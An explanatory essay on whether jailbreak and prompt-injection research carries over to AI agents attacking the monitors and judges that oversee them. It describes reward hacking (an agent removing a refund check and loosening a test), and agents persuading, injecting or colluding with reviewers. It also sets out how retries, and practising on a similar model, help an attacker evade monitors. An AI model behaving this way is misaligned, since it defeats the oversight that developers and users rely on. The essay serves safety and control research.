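# When an AI model itself writes the jailbreaks and prompt injections

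## Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the three kinds of attacker

A large language model is a program that takes in a sequence of words and predicts what comes next. The chatbots ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that their developers have trained further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break rules its developer trained or told it to follow. For example, someone who wants a recipe for a poison might get it from a chatbot by presenting the request as research for a novel. People began jailbreaking chatbots shortly after ChatGPT came out, and developers have since made it much harder but not impossible. According to *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a review of safety research from Singapore's AI safety institute, human experts and attack algorithms still consistently get past the safeguards of leading models. One competition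 produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems in commercial use.

In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in material that it should only read. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs against the requirements of a job. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model does. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never deals with the model directly. It uses the term direct prompt injection when a user types instructions meant to override those of the application's designer. For example, a shopper might get a store's support bot to ignore the store's instructions and write a school essay.

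People use the two terms inconsistently. The programmer Willison (2024) complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) counts a jailbreak as a prompt injection too when the user's message imitates a source with more authority than the user has.

Most of this vocabulary took shape when models mainly answered people. Many models now work as agents that run commands, edit files and send messages, and developers increasingly use other models to check them. A monitor is a model that reads another model's actions or outputs and flags or blocks suspicious ones. For example, it might stop a coding agent from deleting a customer database. A judge, or grader, scores, accepts or rejects another model's work, such as its answers to exam questions. Researchers also sort models by how far a developer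 can rely on them. An untrusted model, such as a newly trained flagship, is capable enough to do serious harm and not known to be free of harmful aims. A trusted model, usually a weaker one, is assumed by the developer not to be working against them. The standard example is an older, smaller model that monitors the new flagship.

These roles reflect a distinction about who is at fault for the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, separates misuse from misalignment by which party is the adversary. The user is the adversary in misuse, as when a hacker gets a model's help to attack a power grid, and the model is the adversary in misalignment, as when it convinces its human overseers of answers that it has the information to know are wrong. The paper counts harm as misalignment only if the model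 causes it knowingly, in a loose sense of "knowingly". *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a broader definition that includes a model advising someone to walk to a car wash to avoid traffic. A workable middle definition is that a model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer and user did not want. The definition includes means because a model can pursue exactly the goal it was given and still cheat to reach it.

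### One stream of text

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives all its text as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. This sequence can include the developer's instructions, the user's question, a fetched web page and the model's own earlier output. *Are You Reading the Right Thing? (2026)* describes how agents therefore process sources that deserve very different degrees of trust through the same network layers, with no hard boundary between instructions and data.

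Older software had a similar flaw. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database executes it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no such fix, because a model only predicts the next token and has no separate operations for following instructions and reading data. He calls such a model "inherently confusable" and thinks programmers may never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection.

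As a partial substitute, developers wrap each stretch of text in tags that mark its role (such as developer, user or tool output) and train the model to give some roles more authority than others. The model should use a web page as information but never follow instructions in it. Ye and colleagues tested whether the tags make models distinguish between roles. They put identical text in different tags and trained small classifiers to identify the role from the models' internal activity, so the classifiers could learn only from the tags' effect. When applied to injected text, the classifiers assigned it to the role it imitated, whatever its tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (here the share of attempts in which the leak happened) rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

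So models learn the boundary more or less well, and training can make a large difference. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against coding agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models when another model was checking their actions, and without that check the average success rate was 0.09%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its own automatic reviewer switched on, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. These are impressive figures for a flaw with no known cure, but the testers had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The test therefore measured attack transfer, meaning whether an attack developed on one model also works on another. An attacker who can tune against the actual target may do better.

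### Who the attackers are

Security researchers describe attackers by what they can access. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot has what NIST calls query access, meaning they can send the model messages and read its replies. The user may know almost nothing about the model, or everything if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Most of the people harmed are outside the conversation, such as the victims of a crime planned with the model's answers.

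A third party who plants text never talks to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced this attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023) and listed places to put the text, including emails, code in public repositories, and web pages that a search assistant will retrieve. They stressed that the attack requires only modest technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model. The attacker has no permissions on the victim's system, so the attack uses those of the model that reads the text. NIST points out that the person harmed is often the model's own user.

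The misaligned model is the newest of the three attackers, and those who write about it compare it to an insider. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that AI models run by US agencies on classified networks now meet both parts of the US government's definition of insider risk, which are authorised access and a harmful act, whether or not the insider intends harm. Shah and colleagues had already proposed treating a possibly misaligned model as an "untrusted insider". *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes further and claims that no test before release can detect what it calls an agentic insider threat. This is true only because the survey defines the threat as a model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. The definition doesn't establish that real models behave this way. CSIS notes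 that no study has shown a deployed frontier model to have lasting aims opposed to human control, while models in staged tests have hidden their abilities, resisted correction and resorted to blackmail. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that staged tests may not predict behaviour in ordinary use, but they point to occasional odd behaviour there too.

| | User who jailbreaks | Third party who plants text | Misaligned model |
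|---|---|---|---|
| What it can write | Messages to the target | Pages, emails, files or code that the target may read | Its own work and everything that goes with it: code, comments, summaries, messages to other models |
| What it knows about the target | Usually just its replies; everything if the weights are public | Often next to nothing | Possibly a lot: it works inside the same system, may see which actions the target blocks, and may come from the same developer |
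| What permissions it holds | An ordinary user's account | None; it borrows the target's | Authorised access to files, tools and sometimes passwords |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly people outside the conversation | Mostly the target's user | The developer, the organisation that runs the model, and anyone who relies on its work |

### A coding agent and its reviewer

The table's columns describe problems that are largely separate when the target is a chatbot, but not when the target is a model whose job is to check another model.

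Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to speed up the part of an online shop that pays refunds. The agent removes the check that compares each refund with the price the customer paid, and loosens the test that would have exposed the change. The program now runs faster and passes every test. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. The agent then submits the program, with comments in the code and a short summary of the changes. A second model has to approve the submission before it goes live, and it has been told to reject anything that weakens the handling of money.

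The agent's summary is a request for approval, which the reviewer's instructions forbid in this case. If the wording gets the reviewer to approve anyway, that is a jailbreak, because the reviewer has broken its developer's rule, with the agent in the role of the user. When agents delegate work to other agents, that role is literal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when one agent hands a task to a second, the first agent's instruction arrives as the second one's user message, so the task looks fully authorised.

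The submission is also a document, and the reviewer should treat its comments as information about the program, just as the recruiter's model should treat a CV as information about a candidate. If a comment contains an instruction to the reviewer and the reviewer obeys it, that is an indirect prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues had in mind an outsider who plants text in code that a model will later read, whereas here the agent wrote the code itself.

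All of this is the work of an insider. The agent has permission to change the shop's software, and the reviewer has to read what the agent submits in order to approve it. The company therefore can't protect the reviewer by withholding the program, the way it can block strangers' web pages from its models if it accepts that this makes the models less useful.

The three attackers become one here because the same few paragraphs, from one author, are a request, a document and authorised work. Some familiar defences work less well as a result. A chatbot company can ban an abusive user, but the programmer in the example has done nothing wrong. David C recommends a simple rule against injection, which Willison helped to formulate: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule is excellent for an assistant that reads strangers' emails, but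 a reviewer cannot follow it, because a reviewer must be able to grant approvals that the agent cannot grant itself.

Reviews of this kind are common practice. In auto mode, a setting of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, a second model checks the agent's riskier actions before they take effect and blocks those that look dangerous or that the user did not authorise. In August 2026 Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans. Anthropic argued that people review badly, noting that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests. When a research vendor inserted one plainly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% caught it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

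Auto mode is designed to guard against both the persuasive agent and the planted document. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the commands that the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's prose, so that the agent cannot use it to persuade the reviewer, and the results of web searches and file reads, which could contain third parties' instructions. Removing these also improved the reviewer's performance on a test set of risky actions. The commands have to stay because the reviewer is judging them. In the refund example, a developer could likewise discard the summary and even the comments, but the reviewer would still have to read a program that the agent wrote.

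In the version that Anthropic first described, the reviewer let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless items that a monitor wrongly flags, was 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. These figures don't measure how well the reviewer handles an opponent, because the 52 actions came from agents that were overeager to finish a task. Anthropic lists a misaligned model, along with prompt injection, among the threats that auto mode should stop, but wrote at the time that it did not see such a model in practice. In a later exercise that came closer to testing the reviewer against an opponent, Apollo Research, a British company that tests models for deception, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of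 real coding work. After Anthropic had strengthened the reviewer, the share of attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were prepared in advance, so the exercise did not test the reviewer against a capable agent that chooses when to attack and how to word the attack.

A reviewer can also fail without being deceived. When a monitor or judge knowingly lets another model's bad behaviour pass, researchers call it collusion, and removing persuasive text from the input does nothing to prevent it. The reviewer in auto mode originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as the agents it was checking.

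### Where the question comes from

Two bodies of research bear on the reviewer's position. Work on jailbreaks is mostly about misuse and studies adversarial robustness, which is how well a model keeps behaving correctly on inputs designed to make it fail. It has produced large collections of attacks and training methods that make attacks measurably harder. Research on AI control, which dates from 2023, examines whether the safeguards around a model would still hold if the model itself were hostile. Researchers typically have a team play the hostile side, using a stand-in model in a simulated workplace, and count how often the safeguards fail.

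The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that safeguards against misuse are not designed to resist deliberate subversion by misaligned AI. They may still resist it, or the AI may have inside access that lets it get around them. Developers already have a decade of ideas from adversarial robustness and plenty of recent data on jailbreaks, and it would be convenient if they could apply these directly to the monitors and judges that now oversee agents.

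There are three views on whether research on jailbreak robustness applies when the attacker is a model and the target is another model assigned to watch, grade or approve its work. The first is that it does, because an input that makes a model fail will do so whoever wrote it, so the problem and the defences are the same. The second is that a model has a harder task than a human attacker, mainly because it cannot make thousands of attempts without being noticed, so defences that only slow people down might be enough to stop it. The third is that resistance to jailbreaks shows how a model responds to other people's bad requests and is little evidence of what the model will do on its own initiative.

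## The view that it is the same problem and the same defences apply

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by Adam Gleave and colleagues at the research non-profit FAR AI, makes the fullest case that robustness research carries over. It divides a developer's models into a main system, which does the work, and helpers, which train the main system or check it. In the refund example, the coding agent is the main system and the reviewer a helper. Another common helper is the reward model, which is trained on people's ratings to predict how they would rate a new answer. Developers use it to score far more of the main system's outputs than people could read.

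Gleave and colleagues argue that most plans for aligning AI depend on helper systems, so anything that exploits a helper defeats the plan. If a reward model gives the highest scores to a certain kind of bad answer, training will make the main system produce that kind of answer. They worry less about weaknesses in the main system, because a system with good aims isn't necessarily dangerous just because people can trick it. Most jailbreak research instead prioritizes protecting the chatbot.

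The essay rates several approaches by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. These ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements. They put the risk highest where the helper's score is used to train the main system, because training then directly rewards whatever fools the helper. They put it lower for tools that only inspect a finished model. Such a model can't practise on the tool, may not know which tests are coming, and has at most indirect control over its own weights. But a lab that has spent heavily on a model is unlikely to discard it over one failed check. It will adjust the training and check again, and every repeat gives a model another chance to pass by fooling the tool. The risk for a monitor that watches a working agent falls in between. The monitor may not be used to train the agent, but an agent whose action is blocked can often try something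 else.

### What happened in Go

In 2023 the authors' best guess was that a moderately well-resourced attacker could defeat any machine learning system that did something non-trivial. Researchers had spent nearly a decade trying to stop small changes to an image from fooling image classifiers, with limited success. The remaining hope was that such failures were a sign of immaturity and would disappear once systems became better than people at their task.

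Go was a good test of this because every game is a contest, so playing well and withstanding an opponent ought to be the same skill. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Gleave and others trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and their opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. The opponent was otherwise bad at Go and lost to amateurs. It steered the game until KataGo had a ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo failed to detect that the ring was about to be captured. Human experts have since used the same method to beat several superhuman programs.

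KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. The updated KataGo defended well against the original opponent, but a retrained one won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move. They then ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat the final defender in 81% of games at a moderate search depth, but in only 4% at a greater depth. They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, to test whether the old kind was to blame, and it lost 78% of games to a retrained opponent.

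Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little effort, but defending against an attacker who can adapt is much harder. The 720 failed injections against Claude Code were fixed attacks. Experts can still jailbreak leading language models, so the essay's guess has held up reasonably well. The Go results are weaker evidence about an agent and its monitor, because the attackers in Go could query KataGo's network as often as they liked while they trained, and an agent at work can rarely query its monitor so freely.

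### Selecting for a judge's mistakes

The Go opponents were built to win, but according to the FAR AI essay, an adversary can also be as simple as the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Choosing by score is enough to make it an adversary, even without malice.

A judge's score can be treated as the true quality of an output plus the judge's error. Choosing the output with the highest score therefore selects for positive error as well as quality. Suppose an agent has written 1,000 versions of the refund program. The judge scores 999 of them exactly right, and their quality ranges from 0 to 10. The last version drops the refund check and is worth 0, but the judge gives it 11. Picking the highest score always selects that version, which a random pick would select only 0.1% of the time.

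If the judge compares only some of the 1,000 versions, drawn at random, the result depends on how many:

| Versions compared | Chance that the bad one is among them | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.0 |
| 30 | 3% | 9.4 |
| 100 | 10% | 8.9 |
| 500 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0 |

Having more versions to choose from leads to better programs, up to about 30 versions. Beyond that, quality improves little, and each extra version mainly makes it more likely that the bad one is among them. The selected version's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who saw only the scores would think things were going well.

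In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average true quality of the selected candidate either moves in one direction as the number of candidates grows or changes direction exactly once. A decline is therefore not certain for every judge. If the very highest-scoring outputs really are good, adding candidates keeps helping.

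An experiment with simulated robots shows the effect in a model that could not have been working against its checker. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a model propose several movements at each step and a checker choose among them. They deliberately introduced errors into the checker, such as incorrect object positions. The model stayed fixed, so it learned nothing from the checker. In one analysis, they discarded every movement that the checker predicted would be unsafe and took the best-scoring one that remained. This led to an unsafe choice 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. The checker had predicted that these movements were safe, so no rule based on its predictions could have filtered them out.

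Yet the robots did slightly better overall. Across all 60 tasks, they finished safely in 47.0% of runs with 75 candidates, compared with 43.8% when the model proposed only one. A perfect checker would have raised this to 49.8%, so the checker's errors wiped out about half of the possible gain. The errors did more damage on some tasks. In one of the worst cases, which involved handing over a soda, the completion rate over ten runs fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which combining several judges reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

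Reinforcement learning repeatedly makes a model more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. If one output happens to score well because of a mistake in the scoring, the model can learn to produce similar outputs habitually. Developers have seen this in real training runs.

The best reason to think the problem is the same is that a judge will overrate the same program whether a hostile or careless agent wrote it or a sorting procedure picked it out of a thousand. Making the judge's worst errors smaller or rarer helps in all of these cases. But training on jailbreaks doesn't necessarily correct the errors that matter. A reviewer could learn to ignore every comment that gives it orders and still approve the refund program because the code is tidy and passes its tests.

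### Misuse, misalignment and the first step

Richard Ngo reaches a similar view by another route in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research done at OpenAI and offered as a provocation. Ngo suggests that researchers stop dividing the dangers of AI into misuse and misalignment. When models were tools, a person who misused one was involved at every step, but a person misuses an agent by telling it to go off and do something harmful. Ngo argues that misuse and misalignment then look identical in many ways "except for the very first bit".

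The technical work overlaps as well. Developers use many of the same tools to monitor users for misuse and models for misalignment. Researchers look for inputs that would radically change a model's behaviour both when they search for a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger planted by an attacker, and when they fear that a model is only pretending to be aligned. Ngo also compares jailbreaking with secret messages between AI systems. In both cases an input can lead a model to do something bad, though a human usually writes the jailbreak.

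Ngo thinks the identity and size of the actor matter more for policy than whether a human or an AI started the harm. A terrorist group with a bioweapon calls for different measures from a state with one, and a misaligned model on a single server is a different threat from one deployed throughout an army. Ngo therefore proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AIs that tries to seize power illegitimately. Outsiders often can't tell who is in charge of such a group, and for most purposes they don't need to know.

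The refund example supports much of this. A dishonest programmer could have told the agent to remove the check, or the agent could have removed it to make the program faster. The reviewer receives the same program in both cases and should reject it.

But the first step matters more to a reviewer than Ngo allows. Deleting a folder is fine if the user asked for it but may be a disaster if the agent came up with the idea, so a reviewer often has to work out who started an action before it can judge it. This is hard in practice. Most of the misses Anthropic examined in its own reviewer were mistakes about what the user had consented to. The comparison with secret messages also has a gap. A jailbreak gets a model to break rules it would otherwise have kept, but a secret message may go to a model that is willing to help, and training that model to resist manipulation wouldn't stop it from helping.

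### Objections to the essay

When the FAR AI essay came out, one critic argued at length that fragile helpers are a smaller problem than the essay claimed. The argument was about training with human feedback, in which people rate some of the main system's answers, a helper called a reward model learns from the ratings, and the main system trains against the reward model.

#### Limits on how far training moves a model

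Developers who train a model this way usually penalise it for drifting too far from the model they started with. They measure the drift by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to the same outputs. A model kept close to its starting point can't easily reach the strange outputs that a reward model overrates. Gleave agreed that this was the main reason to think training might not need robust helpers.

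Whether the limit is enough depends on how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) also treats the score as true quality plus error. Raising the probability of a rare output from q to p adds roughly p × ln(p/q) to the KL divergence. Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that the judge overrates by more than 1,000 points. Training that makes this happen 1% of the time adds at least 10 points to the average score and only about 0.09 to the KL divergence. If errors above a million points have a chance of one in a trillion, the model can gain the same 10 points by producing such an output once in 100,000 answers, which adds less than 0.0002. With errors like these, the model can score as high as anyone likes while staying almost identical to the original, and its true quality need not improve.

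Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed, because the chance of an extreme value falls slowly as the value grows. In a light-tailed distribution, it falls much faster. If the chance of an error above t points is e<sup>−t</sup>, for example, gaining the same 10 points from errors of 1,000 requires a divergence of about 10, over a hundred times as much as in the first case. Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting drift leads to good outcomes when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. The two reward models they measured looked light-tailed. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and conclude that the limit alone can't explain why training with human feedback works as well as it does.

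A reviewer that can only approve or reject can't be wrong by a million points, but this doesn't limit the damage done by a program it wrongly approves.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether training with a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity would make the model honest or teach it to lie undetected. They simulated cheap raters who preferred lies to the truth unless the detector flagged the lie, in which case an expert stepped in. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the trained model lied in more than 85% of its answers. Near that level of accuracy, the outcome depended on how tightly training limited the model's drift from its original behaviour. With a weak limit, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, while with a strong one, lying fell towards zero. A detector that caught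 over 90% of lies mostly produced honest models, as did a training method in which the model learned from ready-made pairs of answers and could not try out its own.

This is good evidence for the critic, with some conditions. Cundy and Gleave were unsure whether such a strong limit is practical for the most capable models, since developers have been loosening it to train models that reason at length. A follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), held the drift constant and used models with up to 405 billion weights. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. But a detector trained on a different kind of material could flag so many honest answers that it became impractical.

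Gleave had also noted a drawback of the limit. A model that must stay close to its starting point keeps any faults it started with and can't learn much new. Developers who want a system to far surpass people at some task will have to let it move further away, where the reward model is least reliable.

#### Repeated retraining

The critic's main argument was that a reward model only has to rate the main system's current outputs correctly, not withstand every attack. Suppose the main system learns to fill its answers with invented citations because the reward model overrates them. People soon see those answers, give them low ratings and retrain the reward model, and the trick stops working. On this account, a fragile reward model just means that developers need more human ratings, and larger models have needed fewer. The critic added that a failure would be harmless and visible early, so companies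 would have good reason to fix it.

Gleave largely accepted this for the simplest form of training with human feedback. At worst, the main system would keep switching tricks and never become useful, which would waste money but probably not be dangerous. The disagreement was about how many ratings it would take. If people have to correct nearly every trick separately, the number could grow exponentially, and developers might as well drop the reward model and have people rate everything. The method also fails when the work is too complicated for people to judge, which is when developers most need helpers. Gleave worried most that rewarding bad behaviour even temporarily might create a part of the model that works against its developers, and that later corrections might teach that part to hide instead of removing it. The critic doubted that such brief episodes would much affect how a model behaves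 elsewhere, and Gleave conceded that either outcome was possible.

The nine rounds of Go training are the closest we have to a test of repeated repair, and they ended with a defender that a new opponent could still beat. This result doesn't refute the critic, who never said that the reward model would withstand a new opponent, but it does count against extending the argument from training to monitoring. During training, a bad answer that gets a high score does little harm before someone corrects it. If a monitor lets an agent delete a customer database, the harm is done before anyone can correct the monitor. The critic was assuming a setting in which single mistakes do little harm, and accepted that robustness matters more in other settings.

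#### The uses of an exploitable main system

The last objection was that overseers might not want every model to be robust. If a model has secretly broken into a server, people who can still jailbreak it may get it to admit this. Robustness research would remove that option, and a misaligned model could use the results to make itself harder to jailbreak. The critic still guessed that solving robustness would do more good than harm.

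Gleave thought this was a fair point about main systems, but not about helpers. Criminals and other misaligned models can also exploit a vulnerable main system, and one that is capable enough to be dangerous may soon be able to repair its own weaknesses. Ideally, the helper would be robust and overseers could still trick the main system, but developers often build both from the same family of models, and training that protects one will tend to protect the other.

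Gleave and colleagues were more confident that the problem is the same than that the existing defences would solve it. In the essay, they gave a 20% chance that researchers would make AI systems robust enough to prevent catastrophic exploitation before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that this would happen afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never would. They therefore preferred what they called fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that still work when some helpers fail. A developer might, for example, stop the main system from querying any helper whose verdicts it doesn't need for training, or use several helpers at once. Three copies of the refund reviewer would add little protection, because attacks that work on one model often work on others. A second helper that examined the agent's internal activity instead of the program would be harder to fool with the same trick.

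## The view that a model has a harder task than a human attacker

Jailbreak tests usually let the attacker reword a refused request and try again without penalty, and they count a success if any version works. This is realistic for a person using a chatbot, who can keep trying and open a new account if the company closes the old one. It is less realistic for the coding agent in the refund example. If the reviewer rejects a program because it weakens the handling of money, someone may investigate the agent and shut it down. On this view, jailbreak results overstate how easily a model could get past its monitor, and a monitor that a patient person would eventually fool may still be good enough against a model.

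The reasoning comes from a debate about human attackers. In December 2023, a researcher who wanted more work on adversarial robustness argued online that criminals might jailbreak chatbots to get help with biological weapons, and that a decade of research had produced no reliable defence. Another researcher, who worked on AI control, agreed with almost all of this but thought companies could prevent such a disaster without making models more robust. Applying their arguments to a model that attacks its own monitor, which neither discussed, takes some extra steps.

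### A monitor that misses 95% of bad queries

The control researcher assumed that would-be bioterrorists are few, are not leading experts, and would need at least hundreds of answers from a model. A company would remove biology from the training data of its main model and sell access to a separate biology model only to customers who proved their identity, such as with a passport. Several monitors, built on different models and reading different parts of the conversation, would score every query. Human experts would read the most suspicious ones, and if they found a real attempt, the company would permanently ban the customer and report them to the FBI. Until then, the customer wouldn't be told that a monitor had flagged anything, so they couldn't learn which wordings avoided detection.

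With these arrangements, even surprisingly poor monitors can catch a plot that needs many queries. Suppose that they catch 5% of bad queries at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and that a plot needs 100 queries. The chance that all 100 get through is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%, so the monitors catch the plot 99.4% of the time. If the plot needed a single query, they would catch it only 5% of the time. The control researcher acknowledged that a terrorist might need only a handful of brilliant answers, perhaps between one and 30, but doubted that this would help much. Even at 30 queries, the monitors would catch 79% of plots.

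The same calculation gives the catch rate that a monitor needs in order to stop 99% of plots:

| Bad actions that the plot requires | Share of bad actions the monitor must catch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 100 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% |

The difficulty of a misaligned model's task depends on how many times it must act. An agent that wanted to sabotage months of research might have to act hundreds of times, and a weak monitor would probably catch it. The refund agent needs only one approval, and an agent that deletes a customer database needs only one command, so the 99.4% figure is not reassuring in those cases.

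The calculation also assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent, which favors the monitor. Suppose that half of all plotters use a disguise that the monitors never detect, and that the monitors catch 10% of the other half's queries. The average catch rate is still 5%, but the monitors would catch only about half of the 100-query plots. This is why the control researcher wanted several different monitors and emphasized stopping users from testing their disguises.

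### The value of a retry

An attacker who can retry freely needs only a small chance of success on each attempt. If that chance is s, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − s)<sup>k</sup>. With s at 1%, 500 attempts give a 99.3% chance of at least one success.

If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failure carries a chance c that someone catches the attacker and stops the attack, the attacker's overall chance of success is P = s + (1 − s)(1 − c)P. The last term contains P because a failure that no one catches puts the attacker back where it started. Solving for P gives s / (s + (1 − s)c). If s is 1% and c is 50%, P is about 2%, whereas an attacker with the same s who could never be caught and could keep trying would eventually succeed.

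The result is sensitive to c. With s fixed at 1% and no other limit on the number of attempts:

| Chance that a failure ends the game | Attacker's overall chance of success |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

Robustness still matters when attackers are penalised for failing. Suppose that training halves the success rate of each attempt, from 1% to 0.5%. An attacker with 500 attempts and no penalty for failure still succeeds 92% of the time, so the training looks nearly useless. But if an attacker faces a 50% chance of removal after each failure, its overall chance of success falls from 2% to 1%. Defences that only slow people down, which security researchers tend to dismiss, therefore reduce the danger from a closely watched model almost in proportion to the drop in the success rate of each attempt.

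### How success grows in practice

Real requests differ in difficulty, so no single value of s describes a whole test. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) studied an attack that makes random variations of a harmful request until one works. The targets were open models with 3 to 9 billion weights, and the longest runs made 10,000 attempts per request. Most of the experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model, at a strength chosen to give success rates of roughly 1–5% per attempt. Because Biroli chose this starting level, the interesting result is how success grew from there.

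Biroli's fitted values imply that, against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the targets, a request of median difficulty succeeds on about 1.2% of attempts and a request two standard deviations harder on about 0.04%. With 500 attempts, an attacker would almost always get an answer to the median request but would get one to the harder request only 17% of the time. With 10,000 attempts, this would rise to 97%. Earlier researchers had described how success increases with attempts using a power law with a fixed exponent. Biroli found that the exponent drifts as attempts accumulate, and a statistical model fitted to at most 100 attempts predicted the results for 10,000. A developer could use such a model to estimate a very persistent attacker's success without running the whole attack.

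Some requests are easier to break than others, and this may give a misaligned agent one advantage over a human attacker. A person who wants the recipe for a particular poison has to break that request, however hard it is. A misaligned agent may have many ways to get what it wants, and if it can tell which are easy, it can wait for one of those. Its first attempt could then have a much better chance of success than the average suggests.

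Counting attempts also does not measure how much work each one takes. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, give the example of two models that testers ask to defame a public figure. One complies immediately and the other on the tenth attempt, yet a test that allows ten attempts gives both a 100% attack success rate. The researchers propose measuring how many computing operations an attacker uses, much as cryptographers rate a cipher by the work needed to break it.

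In tests on two sizes of Qwen2.5, ready-made jailbreak templates succeeded within ten attempts on 99% of requests to the smallest model and 94% of requests to one 14 times its size. Although these rates are similar, reaching a 50% success rate on the larger model took 2.8 times as much computing with templates, and 20 times as much with an attack that uses the model's internal workings to search for an effective string of characters. Safety training had mixed effects on another small model. It cut the success rate from 98% to 75% for an attack that rewrites the request after each refusal, but raised it from 36% to 67% for the string search.

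Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. For models this small, expense alone deters little. The string search took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes each. A misaligned agent might find it harder to hide that work than to pay for the processor time.

Another of their results counts against the view that a model has the harder task. When a small model rewrote the request after each refusal, it succeeded on 97% of requests to the larger Qwen2.5 model within ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 30% chance of success. With a 50% chance that a failure ends the attack, the formula then gives the attacker a 46% chance of succeeding overall. The risk of being stopped after a failure protects a target only if the target already resists most first attempts,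 and that depends on the attacker's skill as well as the target's training.

In the other result, strings that the researchers had tuned on one open model succeeded on 15% of requests to a different model, Qwen3-8B, which they treated as a black box. Success is far from certain at that rate, but an attacker that can practise on a similar model can make its failed attempts there, where the monitor cannot detect them. It then needs only one good attempt against the real target. An agent would have to find somewhere to run the practice model, and a developer who controls the agent's computers can try to prevent that.

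### The cost of checking and the prospect of stronger attacks

The robustness researcher replied that the plan still relied on automated monitors, and would become more expensive or less effective if they were fooled. People might be able to read every query, but paying them would take a large share of a company's revenue. A ChatGPT subscriber who pays $20 a month might send 300 queries, and a reader who spends 15 seconds on each would cost $6.25 at a wage of $5 an hour, or $18.75 at $15 an hour. A monitor that could safely discard 99% of queries would cut this cost by 99%, but only a robust monitor can be trusted to do that.

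The control researcher answered that the monitor only has to rank queries well enough that a few bad ones end up near the top. It doesn't have to be confident that any query is harmless. If a service handles a million queries a month and 100 of them belong to a plot, then at the rates above, people would read about 1,000 harmless queries and five from the plot. That is about four hours of work at 15 seconds per query, or perhaps a few weeks of work if they read carefully, which a company could afford.

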